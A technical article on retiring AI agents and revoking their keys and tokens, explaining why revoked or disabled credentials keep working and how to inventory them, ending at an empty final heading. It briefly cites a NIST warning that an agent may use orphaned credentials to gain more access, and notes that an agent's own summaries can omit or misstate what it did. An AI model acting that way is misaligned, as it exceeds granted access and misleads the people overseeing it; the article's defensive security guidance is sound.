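# Revoking a Retired AI Agent's Credentials: Why Old Keys and Tokens Keep Working

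## What credentials an AI agent holds and what it means to revoke them

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out by calling other systems, for example to look up an order, edit a document or send a message. Nearly all of these systems require a credential, so an agent collects keys and tokens over its working life. Offboarding means retiring the agent and withdrawing all its permissions, and the withdrawal is easy to leave incomplete. Suppose an administrator disables a customer-support agent at 10:00, and it disappears from the management console's list of active agents. At 10:05 the customer-records service receives a request carrying a token that the agent obtained at 09:50, and it returns the records. Nothing has malfunctioned, because the service was designed to check the token without consulting the console.

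### Why an agent needs credentials

The services an AI agent calls treat it as another client program. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, gives examples of what an agent may access, including customer and financial data, document stores, computing services and other AI models. Many agents reach these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between language models and outside tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

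A single action by an agent can depend on more than one credential. South describes how an agent authenticates to an MCP server, which then makes its own authenticated request to the final tool, such as Salesforce or GitHub, often through custom code. The agent may never see the credential the server uses for that request.

Two systems determine whether a credential works. The issuer creates the credential and records any revocation. The upstream service is the one the agent calls, and it decides at each request whether to accept the credential. In OAuth, the usual standard for giving programs limited access to an account without its password, the issuer is called the "authorization server" and the upstream service the "resource server". *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of that standard, allows one issuer to serve many upstream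 services. It leaves communication between the issuer and upstream services to optional extensions outside the core specification. Whether news of a revocation reaches an upstream service therefore depends on how the deployment was set up.

### Keys and tokens

Most of an agent's credentials are bearer secrets, which are keys or tokens that work for whoever presents them, with no further proof of identity. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in every way that any other holder can. The upstream service therefore cannot tell a current agent from a retired one, or from a stranger who found the string in a log file. Some newer tokens also require the caller to prove possession of a private key, so they are not bearer secrets.

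An API key is a bearer secret that a service issues to identify a calling program. It is usually long-lived and often gives access to a whole account. Surapani and colleagues rate its revocability as "manual, irregular", meaning that someone has to remember to revoke the key.

An access token is a narrower credential, with a set scope (the actions and resources it permits) and a set lifetime (the time from issue to expiry). The agent sends the token with each call. A support agent might hold a token whose scope allows it to read customer records but not change them. The upstream service has to enforce that limit, since the token cannot block requests outside its scope.

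Without refresh tokens, short access-token lifetimes would force a person to approve the agent again every hour or so. A refresh token is a longer-lived secret that the agent sends only to the issuer, in exchange for new access tokens. In Jones and Hardt's sample issuer response, the access token has a lifetime of 3,600 seconds, but the refresh token has no stated lifetime. Hardt and colleagues explain that the expiry date is omitted because the client could do nothing useful with it. The issuer may also change the date, for example by extending a refresh token for as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. An administrator may therefore find no expiry date for the agent's access in the agent's own configuration.

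An agent can also use one credential to obtain another, called a derived credential. For example, it can use a key to open a temporary cloud session. The derived credential can have quite a different lifetime from the original.

Some organisations place a credential broker between their agents and the services. The broker hands out credentials or applies them on the agent's behalf. For example, South describes a gateway that inspects the agent's identity token and swaps it for the plain API key that an older service expects. The agent then need not hold the API key, but the key still exists and someone has to manage it.

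### Self-contained and reference tokens

Access tokens come in two main designs, and the difference explains the records request at 10:05. A self-contained token carries its own authorisation data under the issuer's digital signature, so a service can check it without asking the issuer. Here is a made-up one, decoded for reading:

```
{
  "iss":   "example-login",
  "sub":   "support-agent",
  "aud":   "customer-records",
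  "scope": "records.read",
  "iat":   "09:50",
  "exp":   "10:50"
}
+ the issuer's signature
```

The `iss` field names the token's issuer, and `sub` names the party the token describes, here the agent. `aud` (audience) names the upstream service that should accept the token, and `scope` limits the token to reading records. `iat` gives the time the token was issued, and `exp` gives the time it expires. Real tokens store these times as seconds since 1970, but this example uses clock times because they are easier to read.

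When the request arrives at 10:05, the customer-records service verifies the token's signature with its own copy of the issuer's public key. It confirms that the token names this service and permits reading, then checks its clock to make sure the token's 10:50 expiry time hasn't passed. All the checks pass, so it returns the data. The administrator's action at 10:00 changed an entry in the issuer's database, which the service doesn't read during these checks.

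A reference token is a random string such as `r9Xw27Qk` (real ones are much longer). The string itself carries no information about what it permits, so the upstream service looks it up with the issuer, which returns its scope and expiry or reports that it is no longer active. If the administrator had revoked a reference token at 10:00, a lookup at 10:05 would show it as inactive and the service would refuse the request. This protection depends on the service doing the lookup, so a service that reuses an earlier answer for some minutes can keep accepting a revoked token during that time.

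*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) compares two kinds of token. With the first, the upstream service checks the token with the issuer at every request, so the issuer can reject a revoked token immediately, but each check requires an extra message. Self-contained tokens avoid that message, but cancelling them immediately requires a separate channel between the issuer and the upstream service, and no such channel had been standardised when the paper was published. The paper's other remedy is to give tokens short lifetimes.

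A token's format does not show whether an upstream service checks it with the issuer. The service can receive a signed token full of readable fields and still ask the issuer about it. Whoever has to cut an agent off can find out what the service does with the token from the service's documentation or its operators.

### Stopping, disabling, revoking and expiring

People use "shutting down an agent" for at least four different acts, each of which changes something in a different place.

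Stopping an agent's process ends a program on one machine, but the agent's credentials remain valid wherever copies exist. The agent's work may also continue. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that an agent can leave behind remote subtasks, queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations at outside providers, all of which can still have effects after the original process ends.

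Disabling the account acts on the agent's identity in a directory. In Entra, Microsoft's identity system, a disabled agent can no longer authenticate or receive new tokens, but its identity and metadata remain. The account is separate from the credentials. In Microsoft's design, the secrets belong to a "blueprint", a template from which an organisation creates agents, and the blueprint uses them to obtain tokens for each agent. Disabling a single agent would therefore leave the blueprint's secrets valid, since the other agents made from it presumably need them.

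Microsoft recommends deleting an agent's identity, rather than only disabling it, when the agent is permanently retired. Deleting a blueprint also removes the agent identities created from it, and an administrator has 30 days to undo the deletion. South also wants offboarding to end in deletion, arguing that an agent with revoked credentials but an intact registration is a dormant threat. Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that a retired agent keeps its audit trail. The two positions are compatible if the organisation saves the agent's history before deleting its identity. Neither deletion nor a change of state invalidates a self-contained token that has already been issued.

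Revoking a credential means telling the issuer that a particular key or token is no longer valid. Of these acts, only revocation targets the credential itself, but the issuer's record may take time to reach every server. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) stress in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* that recording a revocation is not the same as enforcing it. The revocation window is the time from the revocation command to the last use that is still accepted. Revocation also applies to a single credential, so credentials derived from it can keep working after it is revoked.

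A credential expires without any command when it reaches the end of its lifetime, and the upstream service refuses it from then on. Sometimes expiry is the best option an administrator has. According to CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), a playbook entry from the US cybersecurity agency, administrators can revoke refresh tokens for Microsoft 365 but not access tokens, which expire on their own, by default after one hour. Microsoft has been adding a feature called continuous access evaluation to invalidate access tokens sooner in its Office applications. Expiry and revocation look the same to the caller, because the standard OAuth error `invalid_token` covers both expired and revoked tokens.

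Taking several of these steps together may still not be enough. In an example that Zhu and Wang construct, a controller receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes the token that started it and sees the local process exit. All three observations are correct, but a queue has already accepted a message from the task, and a remote worker then completes the action. In their tests, cancellation alone did not prevent this kind of late effect, but adding a barrier at the receiving service did. The test suite is small and involved no live provider, so the results show that the gap is possible but not how common it is.

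### How agents differ from departing employees and ordinary programs

When an employee leaves, the personnel system can signal the company's other applications to close that person's accounts, often through a protocol called SCIM. South reports experimental work to extend SCIM to agents, which would give each agent an owner and, like an employee, a formal end date. Companies have also run automated accounts unattended for decades, including at night, but the combination of behaviors that agents bring to unattended work is newer.

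AI agents choose their tools while running. An ordinary service account runs a stable program against a known set of resources, as Surapani and colleagues put it, whereas an agent's access can grow without any change to its code. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments because a new tool appeared in its registry. By the time the agent is retired, a list of its services made at launch can be badly out of date.

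An AI agent may create a sub-agent and give it part of a task, along with a token that passes on authority. Often the issuer creates that token and so has a record of it, but some token formats let the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. South calls revocation along such chains largely unsolved, because cancelling the first agent's access sends no clear signal to the agents further down.

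An AI agent's task can run for hours or days after the person who asked for it has moved on. A one-hour access token would expire before a long task finishes, so developers have a strong reason to give the agent a refresh token.

Agents also often act with a person's credentials, so the upstream service's logs attribute their actions to that person. This makes the agent's activity hard to pick out, and cutting off the agent can mean cutting off the person too. Hardt and colleagues describe the same problem with shared passwords, where an owner cannot shut out one application without changing the password for all of them. South favours explicit delegation, in which the token's `sub` field identifies the person and a separate `act` field identifies the agent. An administrator can then see who did what and, if the issuer supports it, withdraw only the agent's authority.

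### The support agent at 10:00

At its 10:00 offboarding, the customer-support agent from the opening case held five credentials, including the token it used to read the records.

| Credential | Minted | Expires by itself |
|---|---|---|
| API key for an outside service | Before that day | Never |
| 12-hour cloud session | 09:30 | 21:30 |
| 60-minute self-contained access token for customer records | 09:50 | 10:50 |
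| Refresh token | Before that day | No fixed end |
| 60-minute self-contained token, passed to a sub-agent | 09:55 | 10:55 |

If nobody revoked anything, the agent's own access token would keep working for another 50 minutes, the sub-agent's token for 55 minutes, and the cloud session for eleven and a half hours. The API key would keep working indefinitely. Anyone holding the refresh token could also extend the agent's access past 50 minutes by requesting new 60-minute access tokens for as long as the issuer honours the refresh token.

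## Why credentials issued before a revocation keep working

At 10:00 the administrator changed one entry in a management console, but all five of the support agent's credentials kept working. A credential stops working only when the service that receives it refuses it. The service will do so only if the credential has expired or the service checks a record that somebody has changed. Revocation can fail in five common ways, and a single offboarding may involve all of them.

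### The administrator changed a different record

An agent's access usually depends on records in several systems. The credential broker or identity provider (the system that holds an organisation's accounts) has an entry for the agent, and the upstream service has its own entry for the API key. Deleting the agent's entry does not change the key's entry.

Suppose a broker holds the API key for a shipping service and adds it to the agent's requests. When an administrator removes the agent from the broker, the broker starts refusing the agent's requests. If the broker had the only copy of the key, the agent can no longer access the shipping service. But if a developer once pasted the key into the agent's configuration file for a test, anyone with that file can still call the service directly. The service accepts the call because the key is still on its own list of valid keys. Amazon's AWS guide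 *Secure access keys* warns that long-term AWS keys stay valid until someone revokes them manually.

For this reason South wants an agent's deletion to propagate to every connected system, so that each one removes the agent from its access lists. Otherwise those lists keep granting permissions to an agent that no longer exists.

The same problem can arise inside one company's identity system. Administrators can block agents with Microsoft's Conditional Access, a set of rules that Entra applies when an agent authenticates or requests a token. According to Microsoft, Entra typically re-evaluates these rules when a token expires or a critical event occurs. Until then, as Graslie explains in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, the upstream service accepts the token it already has, even if the directory shows the account as disabled.

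The directory can also list agent identities that can no longer authenticate. According to Microsoft, when a blueprint is deleted, Entra may take hours or days to remove the agent identities created from it. Checking whether an agent is listed is therefore not enough to establish whether it still has access.

### The service checks only the signature and expiry time

The customer-records service accepted the 10:05 request because it verified a self-contained token without contacting the issuer. Two services can therefore treat the same revoked token differently. AWS's *Ending user sessions with token revocation* describes this for Cognito, Amazon's sign-in service. Cognito's own interfaces reject a revoked token, but software that checks only the signature and expiry time still accepts it. An administrator who tests the token against Cognito would see it rejected and could wrongly conclude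 that the agent has lost access everywhere.

In *API Gateway accepting revoked access tokens from header*, a thread on AWS's support forum, a developer asks why an endpoint still accepts a revoked Cognito token. The reply explains that API Gateway, the Amazon product that screens requests to the endpoint, relies on the information in the token and, for performance reasons, does not check each token with Cognito.

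According to *Inactive token still works*, a thread on the developer forum of the identity company Okta, the company likewise designed its token-checking libraries to work locally to avoid a network call. A team that adopts such a library may get local checking without having considered how it affects revocation.

Some services do get notified of revocations. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that under Microsoft's continuous access evaluation, Entra and the upstream services send each other security events directly. The services can then refuse a token even if it has a valid signature and has not expired. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) lists resetting a password and disabling or deleting an account among the events that can end access.

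Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that a disabled or deleted program identity can lose access within minutes, instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes. This faster cutoff applies only when a supported application that belongs to a single organisation uses Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data. The application must also declare that it can handle being refused before its token expires. An agent could therefore lose access to Graph within minutes while its token for another service keeps working until it expires.

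### A gateway or service reuses an earlier answer

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines the standard way for a service to check a token with its issuer, and allows the service to cache the answer (store and reuse it). Suppose a service caches each answer for five minutes, and at 09:59 the issuer reports that the agent's token is active. If the administrator revokes the token at 10:00, the service keeps accepting it until 10:04 because it is still using the stored answer.

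Richer treats this window as a tradeoff that designers must weigh. A shorter cache time gives the service fresher information but sends the issuer more traffic, and highly sensitive systems can turn caching off. Richer also forbids a service to keep an answer past the expiry time included in it, so caching cannot extend a token's life.

Gateways between agents and their tools may also store permissions. Some keep a permission until a message cancels it, without scheduling another check. If the message is lost, the gateway can keep accepting calls until the permission expires. Liu and colleagues showed this by blocking delivery to some of their test gateways.

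### A derived credential outlives its parent

The support agent opened its cloud session at 09:30 with a key that an administrator has since deleted. The session still works because it has its own credentials and expiry time. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, such credentials last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. Kruse explains in *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key* that replacing a user's key does not invalidate the sessions opened with it. Requests from those sessions do fail once the user account is deleted.

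An administrator can also cut off a session without deleting the account. AWS checks a session's permissions at every request, so a policy that denies everything makes the session useless even if its credentials have not expired. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a version of this policy that denies only sessions created before a chosen time, so legitimate users can start new ones.

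This does not work for temporary credentials created by the root user, the login with full control of the account. AWS warns that administrators cannot change the permissions of those credentials, which is one reason it advises against creating them as root.

Removing the permission behind a temporary credential may not stop the credential from working either. *Temp credentials still valid despite deleted the S3 access grant*, another thread on AWS's forum, discusses storage credentials that outlast the grant used to obtain them. One reply recommends adding a deny rule to the storage itself, since AWS evaluates that rule at every request.

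The sub-agent's token raises the same problem. In OAuth, a program can exchange one token with the issuer for another, perhaps with a narrower scope, to use elsewhere. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes this as a one-time event that creates no "tight linkage" between the two tokens. The issuer may consider the first token's expiry time when it sets the second's. It may also revoke the second token if the first is later revoked, but the standard does not require this.

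Zhu and Wang show why cancelling every credential below the retired agent can go wrong. A sub-agent may work for two parent agents, each with its own authority to use it. If one parent retires, cancelling all the sub-agent's access would interrupt valid work for the other, but leaving that access in place could let the sub-agent finish the retired parent's work under the other parent's authority. To tell the two parents' work apart, the issuer needs a record of which authority supports each piece of work.

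### The service has already accepted the work

Suppose that at 09:58 the support agent asks a mail service to send 400 customer messages at 10:30. The mail service checks the agent's token, accepts the request and stores the job. The administrator then revokes the token. Anyone who tests the token at 10:15 sees it refused, but the job is still waiting. If the mail service does not check the token again at 10:30, it sends the messages.

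According to Zhu and Wang, revocation can stop an action only until the last authorisation decision before the action takes effect. Some operations have two steps, such as reserving an item and then completing the purchase, and the service may check the token only at the reservation. If the token is revoked after that check, the administrator can prevent the purchase only by cancelling the reservation or making the service check again before completing it.

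*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds the case of a purchase request that times out, leaving the caller unsure whether it succeeded. Revoking the agent's token would not show whether the purchase went through, and a replacement agent that repeats the request could buy the item twice. Fewer operations can run after a revocation when a service checks permissions again before each new one. In *Nexus* (2026), for example, a queued read finished after its permissions were gone, but the write that should have followed it failed.

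### What the OAuth revocation standard requires

The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009) defines how a program tells the issuer that it no longer needs a token. The program sends the token and its client identifier, plus its client credentials if it has any. The issuer checks that it issued the token to that program, then invalidates it. An administrator who finds a stray token in a log therefore also needs either the agent's client details or the issuer's administration tools to revoke it.

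Lodderstedt and colleagues set different requirements for the two kinds of token. In such standards, "must" marks a requirement, "should" a strong recommendation and "may" an option.

| Token sent for revocation | Support by the issuer | Effect on related tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh token | Must | Should also invalidate access tokens from the same grant, if the issuer can revoke access tokens |
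| Access token | Should | May also revoke the refresh token |

A grant here is the permission an account's owner gave to the program. One grant can produce a refresh token and, over time, many access tokens. An issuer that follows the recommendations cancels all of them when it revokes the refresh token, and AWS's *The token revocation endpoint* describes Cognito doing this. But an issuer can comply with the standard even if it cannot revoke access tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that revoking a refresh token then does not immediately invalidate the access tokens that came from it.

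The cancellation may also miss the sub-agent's token, since an issuer need not connect an exchanged token to the original grant.

A success reply also doesn't prove that the issuer revoked the intended token, because it returns the same code, 200, when the submitted token is invalid. Someone who pastes in a token with a missing character could receive a 200 while the real token remains valid. After a 503 reply, the program must assume the token still exists and may try again later.

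Lodderstedt and colleagues require immediate invalidation but acknowledge that, in practice, it may reach some servers before others. They ask implementers to keep this delay short but set no maximum. They also forbid the program to use a token after receiving the 200 reply. This rule restrains programs that follow it but does not stop anyone else who has a copy of the token. They state that the specification is not generally meant as a defence against token theft.

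### How to calculate the revocation window

The revocation window can be worked out from three quantities:

- **L**, the credential's remaining lifetime when the administrator gives the revocation command
- **P**, the propagation delay, which is the time the revocation takes to reach the system that answers the service's lookups
- **C**, the cache time, which is the longest time the service reuses an earlier answer

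| Situation at the upstream service | Revocation window |
|---|---|
| It never checks for revocation | L |
| It checks for revocation | At most the smaller of L and P + C |
| The credential has no expiry, and nobody has revoked it at the service | No end |

The propagation delay (P) and the cache time (C) add up because the service may look up a token just before the revocation has propagated. For example, an administrator revokes a token at 10:00, 50 minutes before it expires. The propagation delay is one minute and the cache time is five minutes. At 10:00:59 the service looks up the token, receives the answer that it is still valid, and caches that answer until 10:05:59. The token therefore keeps working for just under six minutes after it was revoked. If it had only three minutes left at 10:00, it would keep working for only three minutes, because the service would refuse it once it expired.

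The second row assumes that the checks succeed, or that the service refuses the token when they fail. This assumption can fail in Legant, a small open-source project for agent authorisation. In one of its settings, a service checks tokens locally but also downloads a signed list of revoked tokens at regular intervals. With a download every 10 seconds and a list that may be 5 seconds old, the window would be about 15 seconds. If the downloads stop, the service by default accepts any token not on its last list until that token expires, so the window can grow back to L. Operators can instead configure the service to reject tokens once its list is too old.

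Each calculation covers one credential, and the agent keeps some access until the last of its credentials stops working. Jobs that a service has already accepted need a separate check because they can take effect even after that.

### The support agent's windows

The table compares what happens if the administrator only disables the support agent at 10:00 with what happens if they also revoke each credential then. It assumes the services receiving the two self-contained tokens check only the tokens' signatures and expiry times.

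| Credential | Last use if the administrator only disables the agent | Last use if the administrator also revokes each credential at 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Access token for customer records | 10:50 | 10:50 |
| Sub-agent's token | 10:55 | 10:55 |
| Cloud session | 21:30 | When a deny policy takes effect, otherwise 21:30 |
| Refresh token | No fixed end | When the revocation takes effect at its issuer |
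| API key | No end | When the cancellation takes effect at the outside service |

Revocation doesn't affect the first two credentials because the services that accept them never check for it. If those services looked up each token, with the one-minute delay and five-minute cache from the earlier example, both would stop working by 10:06.

A deny policy could block the cloud session's access more than eleven hours before 21:30, even though AWS says policy changes may take a few minutes to take effect.

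The refresh token is the most urgent of the five to revoke if someone may be using it. Suppose the administrator revokes it at 10:20, but somebody exchanged it for a new access token at 10:19. The new token lasts 60 minutes, so the agent's access to customer records would continue until 11:19 instead of 10:50.

### Whether the window is a design trade or a defect

Many engineers accept the window in which a revoked credential still works as a drawback of a reasonable design. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a basic trade-off in which a lookup adds delay, but without one a token is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke.

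Local checking also makes the service less dependent on the issuer. Legant's strictest setting checks the issuer's database at every call, so a revocation takes effect on the next call, but the service rejects all calls while the database is unreachable. For some organisations, an outage that stops all their agents would do more harm than 50 more minutes of access for one retired agent. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave the choice to each provider's risk analysis.

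Others see the window as a flaw. *Invalidating AWS temporary role assumption access credentials*, a patent text, asserts that most organisations would recognise it as a vulnerability. This is a general assertion, and a patent applicant has an interest in describing a serious problem. Microsoft's decision to build continuous access evaluation is better evidence, because it suggests that a large provider found an hour too long for some uses. Subramanian and Sengupta also favour lookups in most cases, because they consider the extra delay acceptable now that network access is so widespread.

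A long window is riskier when the credential belongs to an AI agent. An agent that makes two calls a second could make 6,000 calls in the 50 minutes left on the support agent's token. South considers expiry times alone a poor fit for agents that work this fast, and suggests also limiting the number of operations a credential allows.

Providers can also choose an option between a lookup at every call and no revocation at all. With Legant's downloaded list, a service still checks tokens locally, so checks stay fast, and a revoked token stops working within seconds as long as the downloads succeed. The list stays fairly small because expired tokens are removed from it. The service still depends on the issuer for fresh lists, but it can keep working through a short interruption.

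It is therefore most reasonable to call the window a trade when a provider has deliberately chosen local checking, knows how long its tokens last and can tolerate the resulting window. The description fits less well for the developer on AWS's forum, who expected the endpoint to refuse revoked tokens and learned by accident that it didn't. It doesn't fit the support agent's API key at all, because that key still works only because nobody has cancelled it with the outside service. The service has its own record of the key and could refuse it once it was cancelled there. Leaving the key active doesn't make the service faster or less dependent on anyone else.

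## Listing every credential the agent was given or created

To cancel the support agent's API key at the outside service, an administrator has to know that the key exists and which service accepts it. The same applies to the agent's other four credentials. The five credentials came from three issuers, and the agent obtained several of them itself while running, so no single system lists them all. The administrator has to assemble the list from partial records.

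Ideally a team starts the list when it approves the agent and adds an entry whenever the agent gains access to something new. If the team starts the list only on the day it retires the agent, the administrator should copy the agent's own records before stopping it, because some may exist only in the running process's memory.

### Where to look

The login system that issued the access token normally logs each token it issues and the program that received it. For the support agent, this log would show the refresh token, the 09:50 access token and the 09:55 token that went to the sub-agent, but not the API key or the cloud session, which came from other issuers. Also, if the outside service deletes its logs after 90 days, they can't show who created a key two years ago.

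Many organisations keep their keys in a secret store, a system that gives keys to programs on request. Some stores create a temporary credential for each request and record it as a lease, which lists the program that received it and when it expires. A lease is about the best record an administrator can get, and the store can often cancel the credential from the same entry. For a fixed key, the store may log only that the agent read it. If somebody then copied the key into another program, the store has no record of that.

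When an employee allows an agent to read their calendar, the identity provider records the approval and its scope as a consent grant. An agent that ten employees approved may have ten grants, one under each employee's name. Consent grants do not cover API keys, which need no such approval. They also exclude any access that an employee approved at an outside service through a personal account.

Providers often show when each key was last used, and some also show which service it was used to access. This can reveal that a forgotten key is still in use. But the record usually includes only the latest call, so if the agent used a key at 01:00 and another program used it at 02:00, only the second call appears. A key may also belong to a job that runs once a quarter, so a month without use is weak evidence that nobody needs it.

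Deployment settings, such as environment variables and build files, show the credentials the agent received at launch but not those it acquired later. Some of the later ones may be in connector configurations, since each connector links the agent to a tool and often contains the key for it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, a yearly study of leaked credentials, counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of them worked when it found them. It partly blames official setup guides that tell users to write the key directly into the file. If another company runs the connector, the administrator must ask that company which credentials it holds.

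The agent's records are the main source for finding what it created, including sub-agents and scheduled jobs. The log of its tool calls is more reliable than any summary the agent wrote, because a language model can leave things out or get them wrong. Surapani and colleagues note that sub-agents may have separate memories and independent credentials. Each sub-agent therefore needs its own search.

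One way to check the list is to start from the agent's tools. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, head of the security company Orchid, describes an agent that helps new employees get started. It connects to personnel, payroll, ticketing and other systems, each through a token, a key, a service account or a borrowed human account. Katmor recommends recording five things for each agent: its owner and purpose, the tools it can reach, the credentials it uses, the authority it really has, and its behaviour while running. If the support agent's log shows calls to a tool that has no credential on the list, the list is incomplete.

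### What each entry needs

Each entry should let someone who has never seen the agent cancel the credential and predict what will happen next. It should identify the credential by its ID or last few characters and never include the secret, because anyone with access to the list could then steal it. Here is the list for the support agent, with some invented details.

| | API key | Cloud session | Access token | Refresh token | Sub-agent's token |
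|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Issuer** | Outside service | Cloud provider | Login system | Login system | Login system |
| **Accepted by** | Outside service | Cloud storage | Customer records | Login system only | Order history |
| **Scope** | Whole account | Read and write support files | Read customer records | Obtain new access tokens for customer records | Read orders |
| **Expires** | Never | 21:30 | 10:50 | No fixed end | 10:55 |
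| **Parent credential** | None | Cloud key, since deleted | Refresh token | None; a manager's consent grant | 09:50 access token |
| **Other users** | Nightly reporting script | None found | None found | None found | Sub-agent |
| **Who can cancel it** | Reporting team, which owns the account | Cloud administrators, with a deny policy | Customer-records team, by blocking the agent | Login administrators | Order-history team, by blocking the sub-agent |

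The last row lists the people who can stop a credential from working. The services that accept the two self-contained tokens never check whether a token has been revoked, so only the teams that run those services could refuse the tokens before they expire, and only if their software can block a caller by name.

The administrator can use the parent row to trace the sub-agent's token back to the access token and then to the refresh token, and check each of the three separately. Separate checks are needed because a derived credential can keep working after the one it came from has stopped.

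If a search turns up no other users of a credential, the administrator should write "none found" rather than "none", because the search may have missed some, and should record where they looked. The mail service's 10:30 job belongs on a separate list of pending work, with the name of someone who can delete it, because it is not a credential.

### Credentials that other programs also use

The API key is the hardest of the five to withdraw because the reporting script also uses it. If the reporting team cancels the key, both the agent and the script lose access, and that night's report fails. If the team waits until the script has a replacement, anyone with the agent's copy can keep using it until then. Some services can restrict a key to certain network addresses, which would help if the script and the agent run on different machines.

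This kind of sharing is common. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by Postman, which makes tools for building and testing APIs. Postman asked nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives about their use of agents. Three in ten said their agents use the same credentials as any other API client. Fewer than a quarter keep a list of their agents, and 9% have a process for retiring one.

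Better-organised companies are more likely to let agents share credentials. Among those that call themselves "API-first", meaning they design an API before the software around it, 43.2% let agents use ordinary shared credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that are not API-first at all. The API-first companies are also more likely to keep an inventory and to give every agent its own identity. Pogorelec points out that they run many more agents, which gives them more opportunities to share keys. The survey shows only a correlation, and its API-first respondents include many executives and directors, who may not know what their teams do daily. Postman also has a related product to sell. Chehab (2026), in *Enterprises*, describes how the company uses its own Passport software to control agents' access to APIs.

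People put off cancelling a shared key because they don't know what will break. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), an article by GitGuardian, describes how this knowledge is split between teams. A security engineer can see that a key works and is dangerous, but not which services depend on it. The developers who do know are busy with other work, and an alert that gives only a file path and a type of secret tends to sit in their backlog. Other teams manage the identities and the secret store. The "other users" row is meant to record what else depends on the key before somebody needs to know quickly.

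Exposed secrets can keep working for years, according to data from GitGuardian, which scans public GitHub for secrets and tests some of them against the services that accept them. When it retested the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. So fewer than one in ten of the secrets that still worked at the start of 2025 stopped working that year. Secrets found more recently are somewhat more likely to work, with rates of 66% for those from 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025.

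GitGuardian sells secret detection and has an interest in reporting alarming numbers. Its report doesn't give the number of secrets it retested. The sample includes only secrets that someone published by mistake and that GitGuardian could test, and it isn't limited to agents' credentials. Even so, retesting the same secrets is a sound way to measure whether they keep working, and an owner has more reason to cancel a published key than an unpublished one that belonged to a retired agent.

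GitGuardian says that teams choose to do nothing because they have copied their credentials into build systems, container images and several code repositories, and replacing them could cause an outage, but the retest did not measure teams' reasons. Some owners may have abandoned the project or never read the warning. When GitGuardian wrote to 600 organisations about a different kind of leak, involving private encryption keys, fewer than 10% replied.

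### Keeping the record after retirement

Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. These are more useful if each is tied to the credential list. For example, a registered agent could have an owner and an entry but no working credentials yet. An active agent would have credentials, and its team would update the list as they change. A suspended agent should not be making calls, though some of its credentials may still work. It would become retired only when every credential on the list has expired or stopped working.

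Under that rule, the support agent would move from active to suspended at 10:00. It could not be retired before 10:55, and it would stay suspended longer if the reporting script still needed the API key. This is stricter than marking an agent retired when somebody switches it off, but it keeps the unfinished work visible.

An entry should stay on the list after the agent is retired. If a service logs a call from key ID 4471 in March, the list may be the only way to find out whose key it was. Surapani and colleagues also want people to be able to trace and contest what an agent did with their authority, which they may need to do months later.

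There is no settled standard for what such a record must contain. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked the public in February which metadata an agent's identity needs and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its keys. It is a concept paper from the NCCoE, a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's August blog post, *Back to the Future*, draws on the replies and asks organisations to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. If the support team had done this, the reporting script would have had a different key and the reporting team could have cancelled the agent's key at once.

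NIST also warns that an agent may find orphaned credentials, which no longer have an owner, and use them to gain more access. A later agent could then end up using a key left over from an earlier one. NIST acknowledges in the post that agents running on employees' own computers are hard to register centrally. These agents often act through the employee's account and keep fixed keys in local files, so a central list is likely to miss them. NIST continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

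### Calls from an identity nobody listed

Companies usually discover that a list is incomplete when they see a call that should not have happened. Suppose every credential in the support agent's table has stopped working by the end of the day. At 02:00 the next morning, the company's document service accepts a request from a client named `support-agent-test`, which is not in the table. A developer created this client in the spring to test a new version of the agent, gave it a separate key and forgot about it.

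To find credentials missing from the list, the administrator has to compare it with the logs of the services the agent used. Each call that a service accepts after the offboarding should come from another program still in use or use a listed credential that has not yet stopped working. Any other call suggests a missing entry, and the administrator should look for the credential it was derived from and any derived from it. The comparison has to continue for at least the interval between runs of the agent's least frequent job, since one week of clean logs would not rule out a monthly task.

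This check can fail when credentials are shared. If somebody uses the agent's copy of the API key, the outside service logs the call under the same key as the reporting script, so no unfamiliar name appears. The administrator would have to notice that the call came at 14:00, when the script runs only at night, or that it came from a different network address. An agent that borrowed an employee's account is even harder to spot, because the employee may make similar calls every day.

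## Cancelling the credentials in the right order

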